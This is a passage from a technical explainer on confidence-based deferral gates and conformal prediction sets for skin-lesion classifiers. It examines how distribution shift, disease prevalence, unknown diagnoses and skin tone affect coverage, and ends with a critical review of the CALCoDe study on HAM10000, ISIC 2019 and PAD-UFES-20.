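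Coverage is easier to verify for melanoma. A 20% test split of HAM10000 has about 223 melanoma images. If these are independent, five or fewer failures would be enough to show at least 95% coverage.

A clinic that photographs every patient would take a long time to collect more dermatofibromas. At HAM10000's rate of about one in 87, it would need about 5,100 lesions to find 59 dermatofibromas, or about 7,300 if the gate defers 30% of them. Searching a pathology archive is faster, but the dermatofibromas there looked suspicious enough to be removed, so coverage may differ for ordinary ones.

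## Testing the gate on images from other clinics and patients

The thresholds and guarantees described so far hold when new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. But a clinic may buy a new camera, receive patients from another region, or see a lesion with a diagnosis that its classifier was not trained to recognise. Researchers call any such difference between the labelled and new cases a distribution shift.

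A shift can damage three parts of the gate. The classifier may make more mistakes, or the confidence score may no longer rank those mistakes below the correct answers. Even if both work as before, the threshold may accept too many cases or too many errors. The table shows the usual effects of five shifts.

| Shift | Classifier | Confidence score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera or clinic | Makes more errors | Ranks errors less well | Gives different deferral and error rates |
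| Different disease prevalence | Recognises each disease as well as before | Needs a correction for prevalence | Is in the wrong place |
| Skin tone that is rare in the training data | Makes more errors | May be low for correct answers too | Defers some groups more than others |
| Unfamiliar form of a known disease | Is often wrong | Is often high for wrong answers | Cannot separate right from wrong |
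| Diagnosis absent from the list | Is always wrong | Has to flag the case on its own | Was set without such cases |

A clinic with labelled cases from the new site can find out which part has failed by checking accuracy for each diagnosis, which tests the classifier, and the score's AUROC, which tests the ranking. If neither has changed but a new camera raises every score slightly, the old threshold might defer 10% of cases instead of 20%. Raising the threshold until it defers 20% again fixes this. If the AUROC has dropped to 0.5, deferring 20% of cases catches only about 20% of the errors, and the clinic needs a different score.

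### Silent failures on skin images

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* uses phone images from PAD-UFES-20 and lists differences in lighting, resolution, background, viewing distance and hardware that could make learned features less reliable. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) measured how such differences affect confidence scores. They pooled HAM10000 with three other dermoscopy collections, grouped the diagnoses as benign or malignant, and trained a standard image network.

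To imitate a new clinic, they held out every image from one hospital for testing, once for the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and once for the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. In another test they added blur, noise, distortion or changes in brightness. To test unfamiliar forms of disease, they left keratosis-like lesions (counted as benign) and actinic keratoses (counted as malignant) out of training, then tested on both.

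The table gives the AURC (average selective risk) for five scores. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict whether the classifier is right. Deep Gamblers trains the network to bet on a diagnosis and lets it hold back part of the bet, and the amount held back can serve as a score. The last row uses DeVries and Taylor's method, in which the network learns a confidence value during training.

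| Score | No shift | Corrupted images | New hospital | Unfamiliar lesion types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.54% | 0.91% | 0.80% | 49.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.58% | 0.98% | 0.81% | 51.1% |
| Softmax with dropout, Deep Gamblers training | 0.61% | 0.89% | 0.79% | 50.1% |
| Deep Gamblers' own score | 0.81% | 1.46% | 1.32% | 46.8% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.80% | 1.08% | 0.88% | 45.5% |

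At a new hospital, the average risk with the softmax score rose by about half. On unfamiliar lesion types it rose to 49.3%, roughly chance for a two-class task, so a stricter threshold would have helped little. Bungert and colleagues noticed that the unfamiliar benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. The test is extreme because it removes whole types of lesion from both classes, but a classifier trained on few unpigmented melanomas could have a similar problem with them.

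If most images are benign, AURC can stay below 1% even when a network misses many melanomas, so the low figures for a new hospital are less reassuring than they look. On chest X-rays, moving to a new hospital raised the softmax score's AURC from 15.3% to 23.1%.

No score beat softmax across the full range of tests, which also covered X-rays, cell microscopy and lung scans. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better on average, but the skin results do not support that finding. Three dropout scores had dermoscopy figures identical to those of plain softmax in all four columns, which suggests that dropout did not change this network's outputs.

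The averages also hide differences between hospitals. DeVries and Taylor's score was the best on the New York images but did poorly on the Barcelona ones. A clinic that chose a score by testing on images from one outside hospital could therefore pick one that does poorly on images from another.

When Bungert and colleagues plotted the network's features, some malignant lesions from New York appeared deep among the benign ones. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and some were silent failures.

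### Which errors remain after heavy deferral

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, report how a gate affected sensitivity as well as accuracy. They trained five networks to tell abnormal from normal endoscopy images of the digestive tract. They used the 837 images that shared the most common resolution for training and validation, and the 5,909 images at other resolutions for testing.

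The AUROC for detecting abnormalities was 0.723, compared with 0.994 for a random split of the same collection. Not all of this drop comes from resolution. The random split left more than 5,000 images for training and validation, and images of different resolutions may also differ in the device used or the body part shown.

The confidence score also got much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Average entropy was 0.095 for correct answers and 0.509 for wrong ones with the random split, compared with 0.290 and 0.406 with the resolution shift.

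Deferring the 75% of images with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Among accepted images, specificity (the share of normal images labelled normal) was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%. The paper gives two figures for sensitivity before deferral, 41.7% and 46.1%.

Based on these percentages, the gate accepted about 525 abnormal images and 952 normal ones. The networks missed about 204 of the abnormal images and raised about 14 false alarms, so more than nine in ten silent failures were missed abnormalities. About 18% of the accepted "normal" answers were wrong, compared with about 32% without a gate, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that the gate reliably picks out confident normal cases. Clinicians would also have had to read the other 4,432 images.

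The 25% acceptance rate came from ranking the test images themselves, so this experiment does not show how a threshold set in advance would have performed. Recalibration by temperature scaling on some of the shifted images cut the calibration error from 0.172 to about 0.04 but left the AUROC unchanged.

### A different mix of diseases

A gate can become less safe even when the new clinic's images look just like the old ones. In the previous section's example, 40 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas. Suppose a referral clinic sees 120 per 1,000, and the gate handles melanomas and benign lesions as before.

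| | 40 melanomas per 1,000 | 120 melanomas per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas the classifier recognises | 70% | 70% |
| Deferral rate | 20% | 23% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Accepted "benign" answers that are melanomas | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The classifier is as good as before, but the selective risk has doubled. If the clinic knows how common each diagnosis was in the old data (π_y) and how common it is now (π′_y), it can correct the probabilities:

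p′_y = p_y (π′_y / π_y) / Σ_k p_k (π′_k / π_k).

For example, the correction raises a 1% probability of melanoma to 3.2%. The earlier cost rule deferred lesions between 1.5% and 70%, so this lesion would now be sent for review instead of the patient being sent home. The formula assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that each disease looks the same at both clinics.

Prediction sets have the same problem because their overall coverage is an average over diagnoses. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 97% of naevi and 75% of all other lesions. If 66.9% of cases are naevi, as in HAM10000, overall coverage is about 90%. If 10.6% are, as in PAD-UFES-20, it drops to 77%, although coverage for naevi and for other lesions is unchanged.

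Mehrtens and colleagues tested coverage on microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They trained on three hospitals, and coverage missed its target on the other two. It also missed the target on the original hospitals when they resampled the images to change the mix of classes. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

These tests did not include skin images. On HAM10000, coverage without any shift in the data was above the target for naevi and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. A clinic with a smaller share of naevi should therefore expect lower overall coverage.

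If a clinic knows its mix of diagnoses in advance, such as from past records, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration cases to match. Another solution is to use the separate cut-offs of Mondrian conformal prediction, because if coverage is at least 90% for each diagnosis, it is at least 90% for any mix of them. But this only works if the diseases look the same at the new clinic, so it does not protect against a new camera.

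### When average coverage holds and one class fails

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied how coverage for individual classes changes under a shift. They tested CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, without training them further. None of their data are medical. In the main experiment, they set the conformal cut-off for 90% coverage on photographs of a thousand kinds of everyday objects and tested it on drawings of the same objects.

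Overall coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three models, but it was zero for the worst class. With a thousand classes and 50 drawings of each, some classes will score low by chance, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a method with exactly 90% coverage in every class. In 97.5% of the simulations, no class fell below about 70%, whereas 10–12% of classes fell below that level on the real drawings.

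The images the models classified correctly kept overall coverage high. When a model's top answer was right, the prediction set contained the true class 97–99% of the time, compared with 65–75% when it was wrong. Classes the models often misclassified therefore had low coverage.

The failing classes were hard to identify in advance. Sharma and Dutta measured each class's accuracy, coverage, confidence and true-class probability on the photographs. These measures had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with coverage on the drawings, and even the highest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the classes' ranks. Accuracy on the drawings had a correlation of about 0.7 with coverage there, but measuring that accuracy requires labelled drawings.

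They then compared ways of restoring the coverage. The table shows the results for CLIP. Conf-OT uses unlabelled images from the new source to align their scores with the calibration scores.

| Cut-off | Data needed from the new source | Overall coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, set on photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
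| One per cluster of classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| One for all classes, after Conf-OT | Unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One per class, set on drawings | Labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Separate cut-offs for each class, set on the photographs, raised the worst class on new photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. They failed on the drawings because different classes needed high cut-offs there. The correlations between cut-offs set on photographs and those set on drawings were only 0.09 to 0.20.

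Other ways of avoiding labels also failed. Treating the models' own answers on the drawings as labels lowered overall coverage to between 61% and 71%, because those answers were wrong for the classes whose coverage most needed to improve. Raising the target to 99.9% increased coverage for CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the average prediction set then contained 453 of the thousand classes. Larger models were more accurate, but coverage for 10–13% of classes was still below the 70% floor.

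Labelled drawings helped only in large numbers. With five or fewer per class, every prediction set contained every class. With 15 per class (15,000 in total), the worst class reached 50–55%.

Sharma and Dutta also tried deferring images whose prediction sets contained more than five classes. With CLIP, the gate accepted 47% of the drawings, and coverage among them was 88%. With SigLIP, it accepted 74%, and coverage was 90%. Sharma and Dutta do not report the worst-class coverage among accepted images, so the gate may have deferred most images from the failing classes or accepted many of them with sets that left out the true class.

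The worst of a thousand classes will usually look worse than the worst of seven, so zero coverage there does not predict zero coverage for skin lesions. A class can also fail without a shift. On photographs of 196 car models, with calibration and test images from the same source, CLIP had 90% coverage overall but 18% for the worst car model. The more important result for a skin clinic is that performance on the original images did little to predict which classes would fail.

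### Diagnoses absent from the list

A classifier trained on the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 cannot correctly label a lesion outside them, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. It would have to assign one of the seven labels, and the case could then reach a clinician only if the confidence score was low.

Prediction sets don't solve this, because even a set containing every class in the training data leaves out the true diagnosis when that diagnosis is absent from the data. This is the case for a quarter of the images in the ISIC 2019 test set, so a system that returned the full set for every image would have a coverage of only 75%. If a gate accepted 80% of the images with known diagnoses and half of those with unknown ones, coverage among accepted images could be at most 83%.

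*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, a paper on the 2019 challenge, identifies the unknown class as one of the challenge's main problems. In Combalia and colleagues' 2022 validation, the 25 best algorithms gave malignant labels to nearly half of the images in this class. Those errors would mostly lead to unnecessary biopsies, whereas a benign label on an unknown cancer would be more dangerous.

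Also in 2022, Abhijit Guha Roy and colleagues at Google addressed the problem during training. They gave the network examples of rare skin conditions, each with its own "outlier" output, alongside the common conditions it had to diagnose. They then tested whether it could recognise rare conditions it had not seen in training as outliers. Testing on unseen conditions matters because a network that has only learned to reject ten particular diseases may still accept an eleventh.

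Some later work excludes the unknown images. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed all 2,047 of them and tested on the other 6,191. This is reasonable for comparing how well classifiers separate eight known diagnoses, but it does not test a gate on images for which every diagnosis it could accept is wrong.

In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than softmax on entirely new classes. A clinic could therefore keep softmax for ordinary errors and add a second rule that defers images far from all the training data. It would need examples of diagnoses missing from the training data to set the second rule's threshold, and different ones to test it.

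### Skin tone and unequal deferral

Dermatologists describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). Most HAM10000 images show light skin. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a classifier on a balanced subset of HAM10000 to tell melanomas from other lesions. It correctly classified 84.8% of 342 held-out HAM10000 images but only 64.0% of 100 ISIC images of darker skin. Half the images in each test set were melanomas.

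They also built a filter to identify images unlike the training data. It takes an image's features x, subtracts the training average μ, and tries to reconstruct the result from the 64 main directions in which the training features vary (the rows of V):

R² = 1 − ‖(x − μ) − VᵀV(x − μ)‖² / ‖x − μ‖².

An R² near 1 means the image varies in familiar ways. Attia and Mukherjee set the threshold so that 95% of their HAM10000 validation images passed. The gate passed 93.3% of the held-out HAM10000 images and 63% of the dark-skin images.

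They used the filter to choose which images to score the classifier on, not to defer cases. The classifier was 81.0% accurate on the 63 images of dark skin that passed. They argue that failures on images unlike its training data should not count against a model. But a clinic still has to diagnose the patients in the 37 images that did not pass, so it also matters how the filter would perform as a gate.

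As a gate, it would defer 37% of the dark-skin images and 6.7% of the HAM10000 images. Judging by the accuracy figures, it would catch 24 of the classifier's 36 errors on dark skin but also defer 13 correct answers. Patients with darker skin would avoid many wrong automated answers but wait for a clinician far more often. They would benefit only if that clinician was good at recognising melanoma on dark skin.

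The filter's results depend on the classifier that supplies the features. A second classifier, trained on all the HAM10000 training images instead of a balanced subset, correctly classified 82% of the dark-skin images, including about 28 of the 37 that the filter rejected. More training data might have avoided many of the deferrals.

With only 100 images, the 95% interval for the 63% pass rate is about 53% to 72%. The dark-skin images also come from other clinics, so different cameras may explain part of the difference. To isolate the effect of skin tone, Attia and Mukherjee kept each lesion fixed and repainted the skin around it in six tones. The classifier changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases. Training on repainted images cut that rate to 5.4%, but accuracy on the real dark-skin images was only 66%.

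Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, tried to equalise coverage across skin types by setting a separate conformal cut-off for each. They used 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. They measured inequality by adding up the differences between all pairs of skin-type groups and dividing by the number of groups. At a 90% coverage target, separate cut-offs reduced inequality in coverage only from 0.026 to 0.024 and raised inequality in set size from 3.5 to 9.7.

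Skin types I and VI got the largest prediction sets. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because type I had more malignant conditions and type VI had too few images, about 4% of the data. A gate that defers large sets would therefore defer these patients more often, even though coverage had become slightly more equal across skin types. If a classifier is worse for one group, a clinic generally has to choose between similar error rates and similar deferral rates. Relaxing the threshold for that group would shorten its patients' waits but result in more wrong answers.

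Separate cut-offs also require knowing each patient's skin type. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) avoids this by adjusting the cut-off according to the classifier's confidence and a trust score. The trust score is an image's distance to the nearest training image of any other class, divided by its distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. A low value suggests that the prediction is wrong. Kaur and colleagues report better coverage across skin types without using skin-type labels, but their method still assumes that calibration and new cases come from the same population.

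A clinic needs skin-tone labels to check any of these methods, and it cannot safely estimate them from the images. Attia and Mukherjee tried a standard colour measure but abandoned it because shadows, hair or the lesion itself caused it to class many images as dark skin.

### A test protocol

A useful external test shows what would have happened if the clinic had switched on the gate without adjusting it first.

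1. **Freeze the gate.** Before anyone sees the external diagnoses, fix the image processing, the network, the confidence score, the thresholds and any conformal cut-offs. Choosing the best quarter of the test images afterwards, as in the endoscopy experiment, answers a different question.

2. **Hold out whole sites.** *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that splitting one dataset can leave the same devices and patients on both sides. A classifier trained on HAM10000 should therefore not count Vienna images from ISIC 2019 as external. With several sites, leave out each in turn and report them separately, since a score that works at one hospital may fail at another.

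3. **Keep the difficult cases.** Take consecutive patients, including those with poor photographs, borderline lesions and diagnoses absent from the list. Confirm the diagnosis for accepted cases as well as deferred ones, or the silent failures will not appear in the results.

4. **Count by diagnosis.** For each diagnosis, report how many cases the gate accepted and deferred, and how many the classifier got wrong in each group. Do the same for each skin type and camera. If the system returns prediction sets, add accepted coverage and the full-set rate.

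5. **Give intervals based on accepted cases.** The 5.6% upper limit on the miss rate for PAD-UFES-20's 52 melanoma images applies only if the gate accepts all of them. If it deferred 30 and made no errors on the other 22, the upper limit would be 12.7%.

6. **Recalibrate only after the frozen test.** If the threshold is the only part that failed, set a new one on some of the local cases and test it on others, keeping each patient's images in one group. Publish both results, because the first is what another clinic should expect if it installs the gate without labelled cases of its own.

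## One study in detail: class protection and deferral on two external skin-lesion datasets

CALCoDe (Class-Tail Adaptive Localized Conformal Deferral), a system by Akhtar and Tanveer, combines a deferral gate with prediction sets and extra protection for weakly covered diagnoses. On two external skin-lesion datasets, it was the only one of ten methods to keep both average and worst-class accepted coverage at 95% or more with every classifier. It did so largely by listing every possible diagnosis, so the study shows why coverage figures need to be read alongside the size of the prediction sets.

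The classifiers are four models that match images to text. Each classifies a lesion by comparing its image with a written description of each diagnosis. One is OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP, and the other three (BiomedCLIP, PubMedCLIP and Google's MedSigLIP) were trained on medical images and text. Akhtar and Tanveer kept all four frozen, with no further training on skin lesions.

### How CALCoDe works

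Akhtar and Tanveer split HAM10000 into five parts of about 2,000 images each: reference, validation, gate, calibration and test. They kept all images of a lesion in the same part. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that DermaMNIST, a benchmark built from HAM10000 without this precaution, contains 886 images of lesions that appear in both the training and the test set.

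The model first compares the image with five descriptions of each diagnosis, such as "a skin lesion diagnosed as melanoma", and each wording gives slightly different probabilities. For each diagnosis, CALCoDe drops the highest and lowest of the five and averages the other three, then rescales the averages to add up to one. If the five wordings gave actinic keratosis 2%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 40%, the trimmed average would be 10% before rescaling, while a plain average would be 14.4%. Each diagnosis then gets an APS score calculated from these probabilities.

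The second step is a support check, which acts as the deferral gate. CALCoDe considers five scores for how suspect an image looks: its distance from the nearest reference images, its energy, its maximum probability, the disagreement between the five wordings, and a combination of these four. It picks the one that best separates right from wrong answers on the validation images, then compares the new image with the 1,986 gate images:

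p(x) = (1 + number of gate images at least as suspect as x) / (1 + number of gate images).

CALCoDe defers the case if p(x) is below 0.05, which happens when fewer than 99 gate images look at least as suspect as the case. It should therefore defer about 5% or less of new images from the same population as HAM10000.

The third step sets a cut-off for the prediction set. Ordinary split conformal prediction counts all calibration images equally, whereas localised conformal prediction gives more weight to those that resemble the new image. CALCoDe gives calibration image i the weight

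w_i = exp(−d_i²/h²) / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j²/h²)),

where d_i is its distance from the new image in the model's features, and h determines how fast the weight falls with distance. A calibration image at distance h counts 37% as much as an identical one, and at distance 2h less than 2% as much. The weights add up to less than one, and CALCoDe assigns the remainder to an infinite score. The local cut-off is a quantile of this weighted distribution, at a level chosen to give 95% coverage on the accepted calibration images.

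The infinite score gets most of the weight when nothing in the calibration set resembles the new image. If 2,000 calibration images all lay at distance 3h, the infinite score would get about 80% of the weight. Any quantile above 20% would then be infinite, and the image's prediction set would include every class.

In the fourth step, CALCoDe divides the accepted validation images into five groups and predicts a set of diagnoses for each image, using a local rule built from the other four groups. It flags a diagnosis as fragile if fewer than 90% of its images get a set that includes it, or if fewer than ten of its images passed the support check.

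Only after fixing this list does CALCoDe turn to the calibration images. For each flagged diagnosis, it uses the accepted calibration images of that diagnosis to compute a separate 95% cut-off, as in Mondrian calibration. It can raise this cut-off further if enough calibration images of the same diagnosis resemble the new one. The final cut-off for a flagged diagnosis is the larger of the two:

τ(x, y) = max{τ_local(x), τ_class(x, y)}.

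All other diagnoses keep the local cut-off.

### What the proofs cover

Akhtar and Tanveer prove two things. The first is that CALCoDe's prediction set always contains the local prediction set, because taking a maximum can only raise a cut-off. This holds for any image from any clinic, but it also means the protection can never make a set smaller.

The second is a coverage guarantee for flagged diagnoses. If the accepted calibration images of a flagged diagnosis are exchangeable with a new accepted image of it, the new image's prediction set contains that diagnosis with probability at least 95%. The proof applies the usual ranking argument within one diagnosis. It works because the method uses the validation images to choose which diagnoses to protect and separate calibration images to set the cut-offs.

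CALCoDe applies only the local cut-off to diagnoses it doesn't flag, and the theory behind that cut-off is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that simply weighting calibration cases by similarity loses the guarantee of average coverage. Leying Guan's version of localised conformal prediction restores that guarantee. But when *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) tested Guan's method on crime data, the method's coverage deviated notably from the target under local shifts.

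Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, restore the average guarantee by centring the weights on a random point near the new case. They also prove approximate coverage within a group of similar cases if the group is common enough in the data. Neither version can guarantee much for a smartphone photograph that resembles almost nothing in HAM10000.

Because exchangeability is doubtful at a new clinic, Akhtar and Tanveer present their external results as measurements, not as confirmation of a guarantee.

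### Coverage on the external datasets

Akhtar and Tanveer took the reference, validation, gate and calibration images for the external tests from HAM10000. They fixed every threshold before testing on ISIC 2019, scored on seven diagnoses, and PAD-UFES-20, scored on five.

| Dataset and model | Accepted coverage | Worst-class accepted coverage | Average set size | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
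| ISIC 2019, BiomedCLIP | 98.8% | 97.0% | 6.27 of 7 | 20.3% |
| ISIC 2019, OpenAI CLIP | 98.0% | 95.4% | 6.94 of 7 | 7.2% |
| ISIC 2019, PubMedCLIP | 99.7% | 99.6% | 6.89 of 7 | 15.7% |
| ISIC 2019, MedSigLIP | 99.2% | 96.0% | 6.76 of 7 | 9.5% |
| PAD-UFES-20, BiomedCLIP | 99.7% | 96.0% | 4.98 of 5 | 83.2% |
| PAD-UFES-20, OpenAI CLIP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.00 of 5 | 0.9% |
| PAD-UFES-20, PubMedCLIP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.00 of 5 | 40.3% |
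| PAD-UFES-20, MedSigLIP | 100.0% | 99.6% | 5.00 of 5 | 4.2% |

On ISIC 2019, CALCoDe's worst-class coverage averaged 97.0% over the four models. The closest method was sTACP, which adjusts its scores for how common each diagnosis is in HAM10000 and averaged 92.6%. LCP-VLM, a localised conformal method without class protection, averaged 86.4%. On PAD-UFES-20, LCP-VLM and CALCoDe both averaged 98.9%.

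With BiomedCLIP on ISIC 2019, LCP-VLM's prediction sets contained the true diagnosis for 96.4% of all images with a listed diagnosis, but for only 77.0% of the 374 actinic keratoses, missing about 86. In one missed case, confirmed by pathology at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, BiomedCLIP gave naevus the highest probability, and LCP-VLM returned two diagnoses, neither of them actinic keratosis. A clinician who trusted that list could have overlooked a lesion that can progress to cancer.

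CALCoDe included actinic keratosis in this image's set and raised coverage for the diagnosis to 97.0% of accepted cases. If it deferred actinic keratoses at its average rate for BiomedCLIP, it accepted about 298 of them and left the correct diagnosis out of the set for 9. But the average set grew from 5.95 diagnoses to 6.27, and CALCoDe sent a fifth of all images to a clinician.

### How much the prediction sets rule out

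On average across the four models, 1,000 images from ISIC 2019 would produce 132 deferrals, about 684 full sets and 184 shorter sets, so the autonomous informative rate is 18.4%. Even the shorter sets rule out few diagnoses. They must contain about 5.6 of the seven on average, given an average set size of 6.71 and a full-set rate of 79.0% among accepted images.

Of 1,000 PAD-UFES-20 images, 321 would be deferred, 676 would get full sets and 3 would get shorter ones. A clinician has to make the diagnosis whether an image is deferred or gets a full set, so a clinic could count both as deferrals. The deferral rate would then be 81.6% on ISIC 2019 and 99.7% on PAD-UFES-20.

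The next table shows the trade-off between coverage and usefulness for five of the methods, averaged over the four models. The values in the last row follow from the definition of a full set.

| Method | ISIC 2019: worst-class coverage | ISIC 2019: informative rate | PAD-UFES-20: worst-class coverage | PAD-UFES-20: informative rate | Tests with 95% worst-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
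| APS | 44.0% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 1 of 8 |
| Mondrian | 80.9% | 57.5% | 75.1% | 63.8% | 0 of 8 |
| sTACP | 92.6% | 20.4% | 82.1% | 38.2% | 1 of 8 |
| LCP-VLM | 86.4% | 28.6% | 98.9% | 0.8% | 5 of 8 |
| CALCoDe | 97.0% | 18.4% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Always the full set | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

As the last row shows, a method can pass all eight tests and still not be useful. On ISIC 2019, CALCoDe compares more favourably with sTACP, because its worst-class coverage was 4.4 percentage points higher and its informative rate only 2 points lower. On PAD-UFES-20, neither LCP-VLM nor CALCoDe gave a clinician much information about any lesion.

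The class cut-offs themselves bring the prediction sets closer to including all seven diagnoses. The calibration part should hold about 23 dermatofibromas, of which perhaps 22 pass the support check. With so few cases, the 95% cut-off is the highest APS score among them. If the model ranks dermatofibroma last for even one of the 22, that score is 1 and dermatofibroma enters every prediction set. A model that ranked the diagnoses at random would have about a 97% chance of ranking dermatofibroma last for at least one of them.

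Akhtar and Tanveer also tested CALCoDe without class protection on microscope images of lymph nodes, which have only two classes, tumour and no tumour. A prediction set containing both classes doesn't help distinguish between them, so they recounted such sets as deferrals. With MedSigLIP, coverage was 99.8% before the recount. After it, the system deferred 99.7% of the images, and only 11.5% of its remaining answers were right. BiomedCLIP did best, with 78.6% deferred and 92.0% of the remaining answers right.

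### What the support check contributed

Akhtar and Tanveer removed one part of CALCoDe at a time and averaged the results over all eight tests. Half the tests have seven diagnoses and half have five, so the largest possible average set size is 6.

| Version | Worst-class coverage | Average set size | Deferral rate | Tests with 95% worst-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.9% | 5.85 | 22.6% | 8 of 8 |
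| No support check | 98.3% | 5.87 | 0% | 8 of 8 |
| No class protection | 91.7% | 5.68 | 22.7% | 5 of 8 |
| Protection for every class | 99.7% | 5.98 | 22.6% | 8 of 8 |
| No localisation | 90.0% | 5.77 | 22.6% | 3 of 8 |
| No trimming of wordings | 97.0% | 5.85 | 22.6% | 6 of 8 |

Without the support check, CALCoDe deferred nothing and its worst-class coverage was slightly higher. The gain in coverage therefore came from localisation and class protection, while the check sent more than a fifth of the images to clinicians without improving coverage. Localisation may have made the check redundant, because an image with no close match in the calibration set tends to get a prediction set containing every diagnosis anyway. The check could still have improved the accuracy of the top diagnosis among accepted images, but the comparison doesn't include that figure.

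The check was also poor at recognising errors. Its AUROC on the validation images ranged from 0.473 to 0.757 across the eight tests. The lowest value, for OpenAI's CLIP in the PAD-UFES-20 test, was worse than chance, even though CALCoDe had picked the best of its five scores. When Akhtar and Tanveer resampled the validation images, CALCoDe picked the same score only 63% of the time in that test, and 59% of the time for the same model in the ISIC 2019 test.

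The four models deferred between 0.9% and 83.2% of the same PAD-UFES-20 images. Akhtar and Tanveer attribute the difference to how each model arranges images in its feature space. BiomedCLIP placed the PAD-UFES-20 smartphone photographs 5.5 times as far from the HAM10000 reference images as it placed ordinary HAM10000 images, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 times for the other models.

But the models also used different scores, the combination (which includes distance) for BiomedCLIP and the maximum probability for OpenAI's CLIP. A linear classifier could tell the two datasets apart from any model's features with at least 99% balanced accuracy, so the features contained plenty of evidence of the shift. The deferral rate for OpenAI's CLIP may therefore have been low because its score didn't use this evidence.

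A further experiment shows that source data can be a poor predictor of deferral at a new site. Akhtar and Tanveer tested a sixth score, which measures disagreement between the text match and the nearby images. They allowed it to replace the original score only if it detected errors better on validation images and kept deferrals there within a limit. With MedSigLIP on PAD-UFES-20, the replacement met both conditions but then raised the deferral rate by 54.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy among accepted images by 18 points. They left this score out of CALCoDe.

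### Four cost settings

To compare methods on one scale, Akhtar and Tanveer put a cost on errors (c_e), long lists (c_s) and deferrals (c_d). With deferral rate D, accepted coverage A, worst-class accepted coverage W, average set size S and K diagnoses,

risk = (1 − D) · [c_e(1 − A) + ½c_e(1 − W) + c_s(S − 1)/(K − 1)] + c_d·D.

For BiomedCLIP on ISIC 2019, with costs of 10, 1 and 1, this gives 0.797 × (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.88) + 0.203, or about 1.12. The table shows the risk averaged over all eight tests. The last two columns show two trivial rules, whose values follow directly from the formula.

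| Setting | Costs (error, list, deferral) | LCP-VLM | CALCoDe | Always the full set | Always defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10, 1, 1 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety-heavy | 25, 1, 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deferral-expensive | 10, 1, 5 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 1 | 5 |
| Efficiency-heavy | 10, 3, 1 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 3 | 1 |

CALCoDe has a lower risk than LCP-VLM in three of the four settings, and LCP-VLM has the lower risk when the penalty for deferral is high. But in every row, at least one trivial rule, either sending every image to a clinician or always listing all the diagnoses, has a lower risk than both. The risk formula also penalizes full sets and deferrals separately, although both leave the diagnosis to a clinician. In the setting with the high deferral penalty, the penalty for a full set is a fifth of that for a deferral, which rewards systems that return uninformative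 lists.

Akhtar and Tanveer also tested a version without class protection, choosing its thresholds on validation data for each cost setting. They required 95% coverage, at least 50 accepted images where possible, and a useful list for at least 2% of images. In three of the eight tests, no available threshold met these conditions, so they relaxed them. A clinic with the same result could have looked for a better classifier before collecting any external images.

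### Reasons for caution about the results

The classifiers are much weaker than those a clinic would consider. BiomedCLIP's top diagnosis was right for 56.5% of the HAM10000 test images. Naevi made up 67.1% of the test set, so always answering "naevus" would have been more accurate. By comparison, Khan and Ahmad's trained system was right on 89.7% of its ISIC 2019 test images.

Mondrian calibration with BiomedCLIP also produced long lists on held-out HAM10000 images, averaging 6.16 of the seven diagnoses to reach a worst-class coverage of 93.0%, so the move to new clinics doesn't fully explain them. A classifier trained on skin lesions might provide the same protection with much shorter lists. The study doesn't test this, though it would be straightforward because CALCoDe needs only a classifier's probabilities and features.

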